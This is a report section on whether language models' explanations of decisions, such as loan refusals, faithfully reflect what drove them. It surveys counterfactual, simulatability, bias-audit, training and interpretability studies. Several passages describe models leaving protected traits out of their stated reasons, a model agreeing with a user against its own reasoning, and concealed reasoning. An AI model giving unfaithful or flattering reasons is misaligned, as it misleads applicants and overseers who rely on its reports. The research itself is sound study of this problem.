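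Mayne and colleagues report that Matton and colleagues found explanations to be less faithful on ethical questions and when they came from larger models. Other studies have found that size helps or makes no consistent difference, so a lender can't assume that a larger model will give more faithful explanations.

This editing method produced inconsistent cases when Mayne and colleagues tried it. One edited record described a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. An edited employee record turned an entry-level worker into an executive without raising their very low salary.

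### Asking the model to reverse its own decision

A model can also explain its decision with a counterfactual. The tester asks the model to change the case just enough to reverse the decision, then gives it the changed case as if it were new. The counterfactual is valid if the decision flips; otherwise, the model mispredicted its own behaviour.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tried this with ten open models from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. In one task the models judged whether a film review was positive or negative. In the other they judged whether one sentence followed from another. The largest models usually succeeded and the smallest usually failed:

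| Task | Family | Flip rate, smallest model | Flip rate, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 20% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Even the best of these models would give some applicants advice that fails, unless the lender checked it first.

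A counterfactual can flip the verdict and still explain it poorly. In one example, the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" became "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The verdict changed, but so did every opinion in the review, so the reader can't tell which one mattered. Similarly, the invented applicant might be told, "With a long history, low utilisation, no delinquency and no inquiries, you would have got the loan". That is true but nearly useless, because low utilisation alone would have been enough.

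The researchers therefore also measured how close the edited text was to the original:

closeness = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A closeness of 1 means that the texts are identical. The researchers also checked what share of the changes fell within passages that people had marked as evidence for the original answer. They made the request in three ways, and averaging their figures over all ten models and both tasks gives:

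| How they made the request | Flip rate | Closeness | Changes within marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 62% | 0.75 | 40% |
| In the same conversation as the decision | 65% | 0.76 | 43% |
| After the model had listed the decisive words | 63% | 0.80 | 46% |

When the models listed the decisive words first, their edits were smaller and more like what a person would choose, but this hardly affected how often the edits flipped the decision. For the largest Qwen model, the flip rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%, while closeness rose from 0.78 to 0.89. A person comparing the two sets of edits would probably prefer the less faithful one. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for reasons can change an explanation without making it reflect the model's decision any better.

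An edit can be close to the original and still include an unnecessary change, which a tester could find only by undoing the changes one at a time. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), an earlier paper cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, found that models tended to change either far more than necessary or too little to reverse the decision.

### Predicting the next decision

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by how well someone who has read it can predict what the model will do in a similar case. This property is called simulatability, and it is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kortz meant by counterfactual faithfulness. The test has four steps:

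1. A model decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, reads the case and the answer, and predicts what the first model will answer in a similar case.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction after also reading the explanation.
4. The researchers ask the first model about the similar case and score both predictions.

The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

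gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 30% of the errors (0.06 ÷ 0.20), so the gain is 30%. The gain is zero if the explanations did not help and negative if they made the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical. The others covered employees leaving a company, incomes in 1994, responses to a bank's marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five predictors attempted the pairs. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model:

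| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these figures describe an earlier generation. Size mattered among the smallest models, but the companies' larger models showed no clear trend with size. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little difference.

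The result is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information. It is less reassuring for an individual applicant, since a reader of GPT-5.2's explanations would still mispredict about 18% of its decisions in similar cases. Some of those errors are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer twice. But randomness explains only part of the shortfall, since an ideal predictor who always knew each model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35%.

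The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points, and the other three by 11 or 12. Without explanations, the five predictors wrongly expected the model to change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations lowered that range to between 12% and 20%. A predictor that always expected the same answer would never make this mistake, but it would miss every real change. So part of the gain may come from making predictors more cautious about predicting a change, rather than from telling them which factors matter.

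Written reasoning helped predictors less than the explanations that models gave users, even though the Qwen 3 models' reasoning was more than five times as long on average. This may be because only the final explanation required the model to pick out the important factors. A short, accurate explanation could therefore be more useful to a loan applicant than the full reasoning.

### Explanations that mislead

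Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors wrongly predict the model's decision in a similar case after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The definition does not require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so the explanation may not have caused all of these errors.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit a barrier, which would kill the four men inside, and swerving into four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose the barrier and explained that a car should generally keep its course rather than swerve into people. A reader who relied on this explanation would have expected it to keep the car on course when the researchers swapped the genders, but it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men and spared the women, which the explanation did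 not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal.

The dilemmas produced the lowest average gain of any dataset, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. Some models' explanations increased the predictors' errors. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had a gain of −30% on the dilemmas. Loan decisions are perhaps more like the diabetes task, since both use a few measurements to predict a fairly clear outcome. But in either setting, a model may have learned to omit the influence of gender or race from its explanations, and a good average gain would not rule that out.

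The test handles uncertain explanations badly. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked arbitrarily between two equivalent outcomes. If that was true, its choice would vary across repeated runs, but Mayne and colleagues ran each case only once in the main test, so they couldn't tell whether the explanation was true. The same problem would arise for a borderline loan applicant.

### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

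A convincing explanation might help a reader whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These comparisons used the three strongest models in each family:

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
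| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she was new, while Claude's stressed her low pay for her age and education. The researchers then changed her details to show a longer time in the job and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not, as each model's explanation had implied. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' new answers when they read the model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

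Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide, though the advantage is small. In each model family, another model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain in predicting decisions, so most of the value seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. A lender could get much of the same benefit by asking a different model to explain a refusal, but coming from another model would not make the explanation more trustworthy.

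Karvonen and colleagues reached a less favourable result six months later. Their system searches for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers and then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the output of a short computer program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. This measured effect supports the counterfactual explanation that the names caused the mistake. The system produces thousands of explanations of this kind.

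These experiments are a harder test of self-explanations. An observer reads a transcript and judges whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it shifted it by 15 or less. Even the false claims that an edit would change the behaviour are plausible, because they came from guesses the investigating model chose to test. Explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their claims about edits were confident and specific but often wrong.

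The researchers looked for privileged access by training two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the results of such experiments. One version of each model learned from experiments on itself, and another learned from experiments on the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so neither seemed to have inside knowledge of itself.

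The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, because Mayne and colleagues examined larger models' explanations of ordinary cases, while Karvonen and colleagues tested trained predictions by small models about surprising behaviour. But refused applicants are more likely to want an explanation when the refusal is surprising, so the newer result, on surprising behaviour, is more worrying for lenders.

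### Protected traits that go unmentioned

The omissions that matter most in law involve characteristics such as race, sex and religion. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for factors that affected a model's decisions but were missing from its written reasoning. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30% of its responses to pairs of files that received different decisions. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counted as citing it, but only repeating it from the file did not.

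In the religion example, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the relevant responses. In five of the seven models, gender affected hiring decisions without being mentioned in the reasoning. All five favoured women, usually by 3 to 5 percentage points. Five models also favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. Gender also had smaller unmentioned effects on loan decisions in five models, again favouring women. The researchers caution that something else in the edited files may have influenced the direction of these effects.

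Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often wrote that such facts were irrelevant to underwriting. The method counts that as disclosure even if the fact did affect the decision, so Grok's good result shows that it mentions race openly, but not that its statements about race are true.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons models give for their decisions. The researchers took real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused in 2023 and gave four small open models two versions of each. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions and the neighbourhood's income level was matched to within 10%, but its share of minority residents changed. This produced 8,373 pairs. The models always gave the same output for the same prompt, so chance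 could not explain any difference.

Three of the four models refused applicants from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B in New York, where it refused 54.7% of applications placed in mostly Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications placed in mostly White ones. The models had to choose their reasons from nine standard codes, such as debt, credit history, collateral and "other". None of the codes refers to the neighbourhood, so a model whose decision depended on location could not give a faithful reason, except perhaps by choosing "other", which would not explain the refusal to the applicant.

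The models' stated reasons also changed when the decision stayed the same. Among New York applications that Llama 3.1 8B refused in both versions, it cited collateral 39.7% of the time when the property was in a Hispanic area and 25.4% when it was in a White area, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the prompt included no credit history. Under Regulation B, a lender that gave applicants that reason would be citing a factor it had not considered.

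Mistral 7B's decisions were almost the same for Hispanic and White areas, but the reasons it gave differed widely. It gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of refusals in Hispanic areas of New York and for 7.7% of the same refusals in White areas. An audit that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference, and applicants given "other" as a reason would have had much less to dispute.

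Instructions to be fair did not solve the problem. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusals from 12 percentage points to 5.6, but the model then began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods. With a general instruction to avoid discrimination, models gave "other" significantly more often to minority neighbourhoods in 35 of 60 comparisons, up from 20. The prompts lacked basic facts such as credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Larger models may also behave differently.

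Some audits find no overall disparity. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of loan applications with typically White and typically Black names. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, a difference well within chance. But 22 applicants got a different decision when their name changed, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. Unless those changes were random, an explanation that left out the name would have been wrong for each of those applicants.

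In the income predictions that Mayne and colleagues studied, changing a person's education made an explanation more likely to be highly misleading, but changing their race, sex or age did not. They think models mostly struggle to describe how they use the factors most relevant to the task. They also give a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and attributed this mainly to her executive job. It reversed the prediction for a Black divorced woman with the same job. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, but both changed at once, so the pair does not show which of them mattered.

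### Why the tests reach different verdicts

The same explanations can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a model's decisions depend heavily on utilisation and slightly on religion, and its explanations cite only utilisation. Readers will predict most of its decisions correctly, so the simulatability gain will be high. The explanations will fail a test for unmentioned factors, because religion changed some decisions and the explanations never mentioned it. Both results are right. The gain measures how much of the model's behaviour the explanations account for, and an influence can be unlawful even if it makes almost no difference to that total.

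Some tests of faithfulness do not measure what an applicant needs to know, which is whether the factors in an explanation affected the decision. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* describes one in which the model receives the original question along with an explanation rewritten to support a different answer. If the model switches its answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. The switch shows that the model follows explanations when it reads them, but it could do so even if the factors in the original explanation had not affected its decision.

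Audits of hiring systems may use a still weaker standard. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) checks whether a model's reasons are consistent with the candidate's résumé, and acknowledges that this does not show whether the reasons reflect the model's internal computation. Nor does the check establish counterfactual faithfulness. "The candidate has only two years of experience" may be true even if the model rejected the candidate for something else.

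Test results depend as much on the choice of cases as on the choice of measure. Mayne and colleagues found smaller gains as the second case became less like the first, so testing on very similar cases will give better results. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour that was already hard to explain, which probably makes self-explanations look worse than they would on routine decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that a test should allow for models that answer differently each time, and that a single run can't establish faithfulness.

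None of these experiments gave the model a strong reason to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model that was trying to conceal its reasoning. Even without that goal, a lender's model may learn to give reasons that applicants accept if the lender rewards explanations that lead to fewer complaints. Results from tests run before that training would then no longer apply to the model.

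## Ways to make language model decisions explainable

Training can also improve explanations, if the reward depends on their accuracy instead of on how applicants react. A lender has three other options: read the model's internal activity, store each case and later run the model on changed versions of it, or have the model read documents while a simple rule makes the decision. The table shows what the invented lender might tell its refused applicant under each approach.

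| Approach | What the applicant might learn | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to explain itself | "High utilisation counted most against you." | The ability to retrain the model |
| Read internal activity | "The model's internal signal for heavy borrowing pushed it towards refusal." | Access to the model's internals |
| Store the case and test it | "With low utilisation, your chance of refusal would have been 55% instead of 70%." | The stored file and the same model |
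| Let a simple rule decide | "Your score was 9.5 and the limit is 6. With low utilisation it would have been 5.5." | Factors that a model can read from documents |

### Training models to explain themselves

Nobody can write correct explanations for a model to copy, because whether an explanation is correct depends on how that model behaves. Researchers therefore change an input, check whether the model's answer changes, and reward explanations that fit the result.

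*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* trains a model to mention an inserted word in its explanation only when that word changes its answer. For example, a question might state that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and ask why, and the model might answer "to be helpful". The researchers then insert "secretly" before "stayed late". If the answer changes to "to take credit", they reward the model for mentioning the new word in its explanation. If the answer stays the same, they reward it for leaving the word out. Training raised the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the answer and its appearance in the explanation from near zero to as much as 0.664. The correlation reached 0.691 on a dataset not used in training.

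The skill carried over poorly to other kinds of cue. Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on inserted words, reached 0.178 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Qwen3 8B showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not help either model with inserted words. The researchers recorded which cues mattered before training began and never updated the record, so some of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old record rather than from better explanations.

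The same researchers trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a cue had changed their decision. These copies got much better at detecting influential cues, but when explaining a decision, they often still wrote that the cue had no effect. A model can apparently learn to detect an influence without learning to report it, so the reward has to apply to the explanation itself.

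Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the prediction test into a training method:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and let the model reason and answer.
2. Have a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first would answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, let the first model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction is right.
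4. Train the first model to produce reasoning like the successes and unlike the failures.

This training does not discourage a model from following cues. In one example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and said they thought it had not. The trained model reasoned that most people would call it wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and sided with the user. A loan model trained this way might disclose that a letter's formal tone helped an applicant, yet continue to favor formal letters.

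Hase and Potts score the reasoning on whether the second model can tell influential cues from harmless ones:

score = √(share of influential cues detected × share of harmless cues recognised as harmless)

A model that mentions 75% of cues whether or not they matter would score √(0.75 × 0.25), or 43%. On general-knowledge questions, training raised the score of Qwen3 235B from 34% to 72%. Describing the test in the model's instructions also helped, but much less. For cues that count against an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Those cues relied on negation, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, and language models may handle negation badly. Letters from loan applicants often contain negation, as in "I have never missed a payment".

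The method helped much less with more general changes, such as asking the same question about something else or reversing it from "most" to "least", where training improved predictions by about 2 percentage points. On legal questions, predictions improved because the model answered more consistently, and its reasoning became no more useful. Training on cues did not help with general changes, or vice versa. Training also usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by 1 or 2 points.

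Feature attribution can supply the training examples instead. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, masked each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name it. For a model with 13 billion parameters that judged whether tweets were positive or negative, removing the word it named changed the answer 14% of the time before training and 26% after. Even removing the most influential word changed the answer only 30% of the time, because often no single word determines the answer, so a short list of words may be the wrong format for explaining many decisions.

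Models trained to name words in tweets also improved slightly on two other tasks, by 7 and 4 percentage points. Preparing the data and training the larger model took about 43 hours of computing on data-centre chips. After learning to name influential words, the larger model's accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 82% to 60%, although Doi and colleagues describe accuracy as largely intact. A lender would have to check that its loan decisions had not also become less accurate.

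In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) leave the decision system unchanged and train a copy of it to explain the decisions, much as the Harvard group wanted to separate the two. Their copy of Qwen3 8B learned to predict whether the original would change its answer if someone removed a hint, and what the new answer would be. It got both right 83% of the time, up from 9% before training. A Llama model with the same training was right 58% of the time.

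Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage for a model predicting itself, even with the same two models. The advantage may be limited to narrow questions, because their experiments covered many kinds of behaviour while this experiment used a single kind of hint. Li and colleagues also write that such descriptions "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios", which presumably include lending.

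This training can improve both properties, but only for the kinds of change it covers. A lender would have to train and test on loan files with altered details, from utilisation to the applicant's name. The computing can be cheap, since a small version of Hase and Potts's experiment costs about $6 and takes two and a half hours. Producing the altered files and repeating the tests each time the lender retrains the model would probably cost more.

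### Reading the model's internal activity

While a language model processes a file, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that match something a person would recognise, and call the patterns features. They can estimate how strongly each feature pushed the model towards its output, then check the estimate by altering the feature and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

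*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem using a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Tracing its features indicated that it had worked out its own answer while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The same technique might show that a loan model had decided to refuse a loan before it read the applicant's letter.

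One method translates a language model's activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activation. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

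The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the descriptions indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Some other results were odd, so the descriptions probably captured only part of the plan.

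Internal methods are best suited to local explanation, and they can reveal factors that nobody thought to list. Some descriptions included a user's gender or occupation, which the model had inferred from context. That would help someone investigating proxies in loan files. But a model can represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision, so the investigator would still have to test whether it affected the decision.

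Counterfactual faithfulness concerns changes to the file, so altering a feature inside the model does not establish it either. Suppressing a feature for heavy borrowing might reverse a refusal, but lowering the card balance might not, because the model could infer heavy borrowing from another entry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes changed the input as well, including when they studied why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to English messages. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They later traced the behavior to training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies, which no change to the message could have revealed.

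The descriptions also contain made-up claims. One stated incorrectly that a text about Korean historical records referred to a particular chronicle. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, but a loan notice consists mostly of specific details.

More basically, a method may find patterns where none exist. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained "significant" brain activity from a standard statistical analysis. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings that have learned nothing. Anyone who offers an internal explanation of a loan refusal could be required to run the same method on a random network as a control.

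Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how its models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proven difficult and that the team has turned to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text looks more promising, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team is developing them partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

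Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If so, tracing a decision should become easier, though someone would still have to condense the effects of many neurons into a reason that an applicant could use.

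For many lenders, the main obstacle is access to the model's internals. A lender that rents a model from a provider usually sees only its outputs, so it would depend on the provider to examine the internals. A lender that runs an open model can examine them itself, if it can hire people with the skills.

### Storing each case and testing it afterwards

The most direct way to learn what would have changed a decision is to change the file and run the model again. This measures the model's behaviour without relying on the model's account of itself, so it serves counterfactual faithfulness better than training or internal methods do. Testing enough factors to see which have the largest effects also provides a local explanation.

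It works only if the lender has kept the right records. For each decision, these should include:

- the complete prompt, with the lender's instructions, the applicant's documents exactly as the model received them, and the permitted answers in their original order;
- the exact version of the model, and a way to run it again;
- the settings, such as the temperature, the software and the type of processor;
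- the output, with any written reasoning and probabilities, and whatever happened afterwards, such as an employee's change to the decision.

Omitting small details can make the test unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reversing the order of the permitted answers changed many of one model's classifications, and Suzuki found that verdicts changed from one day to the next under the same model name. A lender can keep a copy of an open model, but if it rents a model, it needs a contract that keeps the same version available for as long as applicants can bring a complaint.

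Suppose the applicant complains a year later. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Run the original file repeatedly to estimate its probability of refusal, and check that the stored decision is consistent with it.
2. Run a version that differs only in wording, to see how much the probability moves when nothing important has changed.
3. Change the factors that the applicant asks about, one at a time and then in pairs.
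4. Report the changes that move the probability clearly more than the rewording did, with the probability before and after.

The changed versions should stay close to the original. Mayne and colleagues point out that a distant one tests assumptions that no explanation of the original decision could cover. In their example, taken from earlier research, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by giving their weights as 2 grams and 1 gram. A reader of this explanation still can't predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that also depends on the weight it assigns to the bill. Likewise, replacing a salaried applicant with a self-employed one brings in how the model treats tax returns and irregular income, which played no part in the original refusal.

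A lender can run these tests itself, but then it also chooses which results to report. An independent auditor could put the applicant's questions to the model without showing the applicant the prompt or the model, which would protect trade secrets. The auditor would need assurance that the lender had not altered the records. For example, the lender could send the auditor a cryptographic hash of each record on the day of the decision. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny edit to the file produces a different code. To check that the model is the one that made the decisions, the auditor could rerun a sample of old cases and compare the results with the stored outputs.

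Answering a single complaint takes a moderate amount of computation. At 160 runs per version, ten questions about one file take 1,920 runs, including those for the original and the reworded version. The lender also has to keep every complete application for years, including personal letters and bank statements, which puts all applicants' privacy at risk to help the few who complain.

Testing covers only the factors that somebody has proposed, so the other approaches can help by suggesting factors, even when they are unreliable. If a description of the model's activations refers to the applicant's nationality, for example, the tester can change the nationality in the file and see whether the decision changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their own tool to suggest hypotheses that slower methods then check. A lender could ask the model for its reasons, test each one on a changed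 file, and send the applicant only those that pass. This would remove false reasons from the letter, but the letter would still omit any influence that no method had suggested.

### Letting a simple rule decide

The remaining approach uses the language model only to extract the factors from the applicant's documents. A short published rule, such as the invented lender's formula, then turns those factors into a decision.

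In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that important decisions should come from models that people can read, rather than from opaque models with separate explanations. She argued that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, the opaque model would be unnecessary. If the explanation is right in 90% of cases, people can't tell whether their case is among the 10% where it is wrong.

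Rudin argued that, contrary to a common objection, readable models are generally as accurate as opaque ones on structured data with meaningful factors, such as the entries in a credit file. One of her examples was a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reported that the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial scoring tool.

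Her argument against separate explanations is strongest when the explanation is a simplified model meant to cover many cases. It is weaker against a single counterfactual statement that the lender has checked by running the model, because such a statement can be exactly true even if nobody understands the system. But a readable rule gives the applicant more than a few checked statements do. Anyone who has the formula can work out every change that would have led to approval, without running anything or trusting the lender to choose which changes to report.

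One objection is that the extraction step is itself a language model's decision and needs explaining too. Suppose the invented lender counts utilisation as high above 50%. An applicant has a card balance of £1,800 and a credit limit of £9,000, so their utilisation is 20%. The model mistakes the £2,000 cash withdrawal limit on the statement for the credit limit and reports a utilisation of 90%. The score is then 9.5 instead of 5.5, and the lender refuses a loan it should have granted under its own rule.

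The explanation "With low utilisation, you would have got the loan" is true of the rule but misleading, because the applicant already has low utilisation and may respond by paying off a debt that was never the problem. The formula explains how the lender used the 90% figure, but not where the figure came from.

This mistake is still easier to correct than a bad overall judgement by a language model. If the letter says "We read your balance as £1,800 and your limit as £2,000", the applicant can compare both numbers with the statement and see the error without knowing why the model misread the page. The lender could also ask the model to copy out the line it used. Quotations are poor evidence of what influenced a decision, but here the applicant only has to check whether the line gives the credit limit.

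Extraction also has right answers, so a lender can measure the model's error rate by having employees read a sample of the same documents. Even low error rates add up. If the model reads each of four factors correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about 8% of files will contain at least one mistake. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. If the confusing statement comes from a bank that mainly serves recent immigrants, those immigrants will receive most of the wrongful refusals, even though the same rule applies to everyone. The lender can check for this by comparing error rates between groups and by rerunning the extraction on statements with a different name or layout.

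In a split design, the lender can give the model only the page it needs for each factor, with the name removed. The model then reads the statement without having seen the applicant's letter, so no test is needed to establish that the letter's tone can't affect the utilisation figure. This protection isn't possible when the model reads the whole file.

However, the rule ignores anything the lender has not made into a factor. Rudin's claim about accuracy concerned structured data, and it may not hold for free text, which is the reason a lender would use a language model. A lender could test this by comparing how well the rule and the full model predict repayment on past loans.

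Lenders may be tempted to recover the lost information by adding factors that call for judgement, such as "has a good excuse for the missed payment". Employees can't verify the model's answers to these by checking a page, and different runs of the model may give different answers. The formula would be as readable as before, but if an applicant lost the loan because the model rejected their excuse, it wouldn't explain why the model rejected it.
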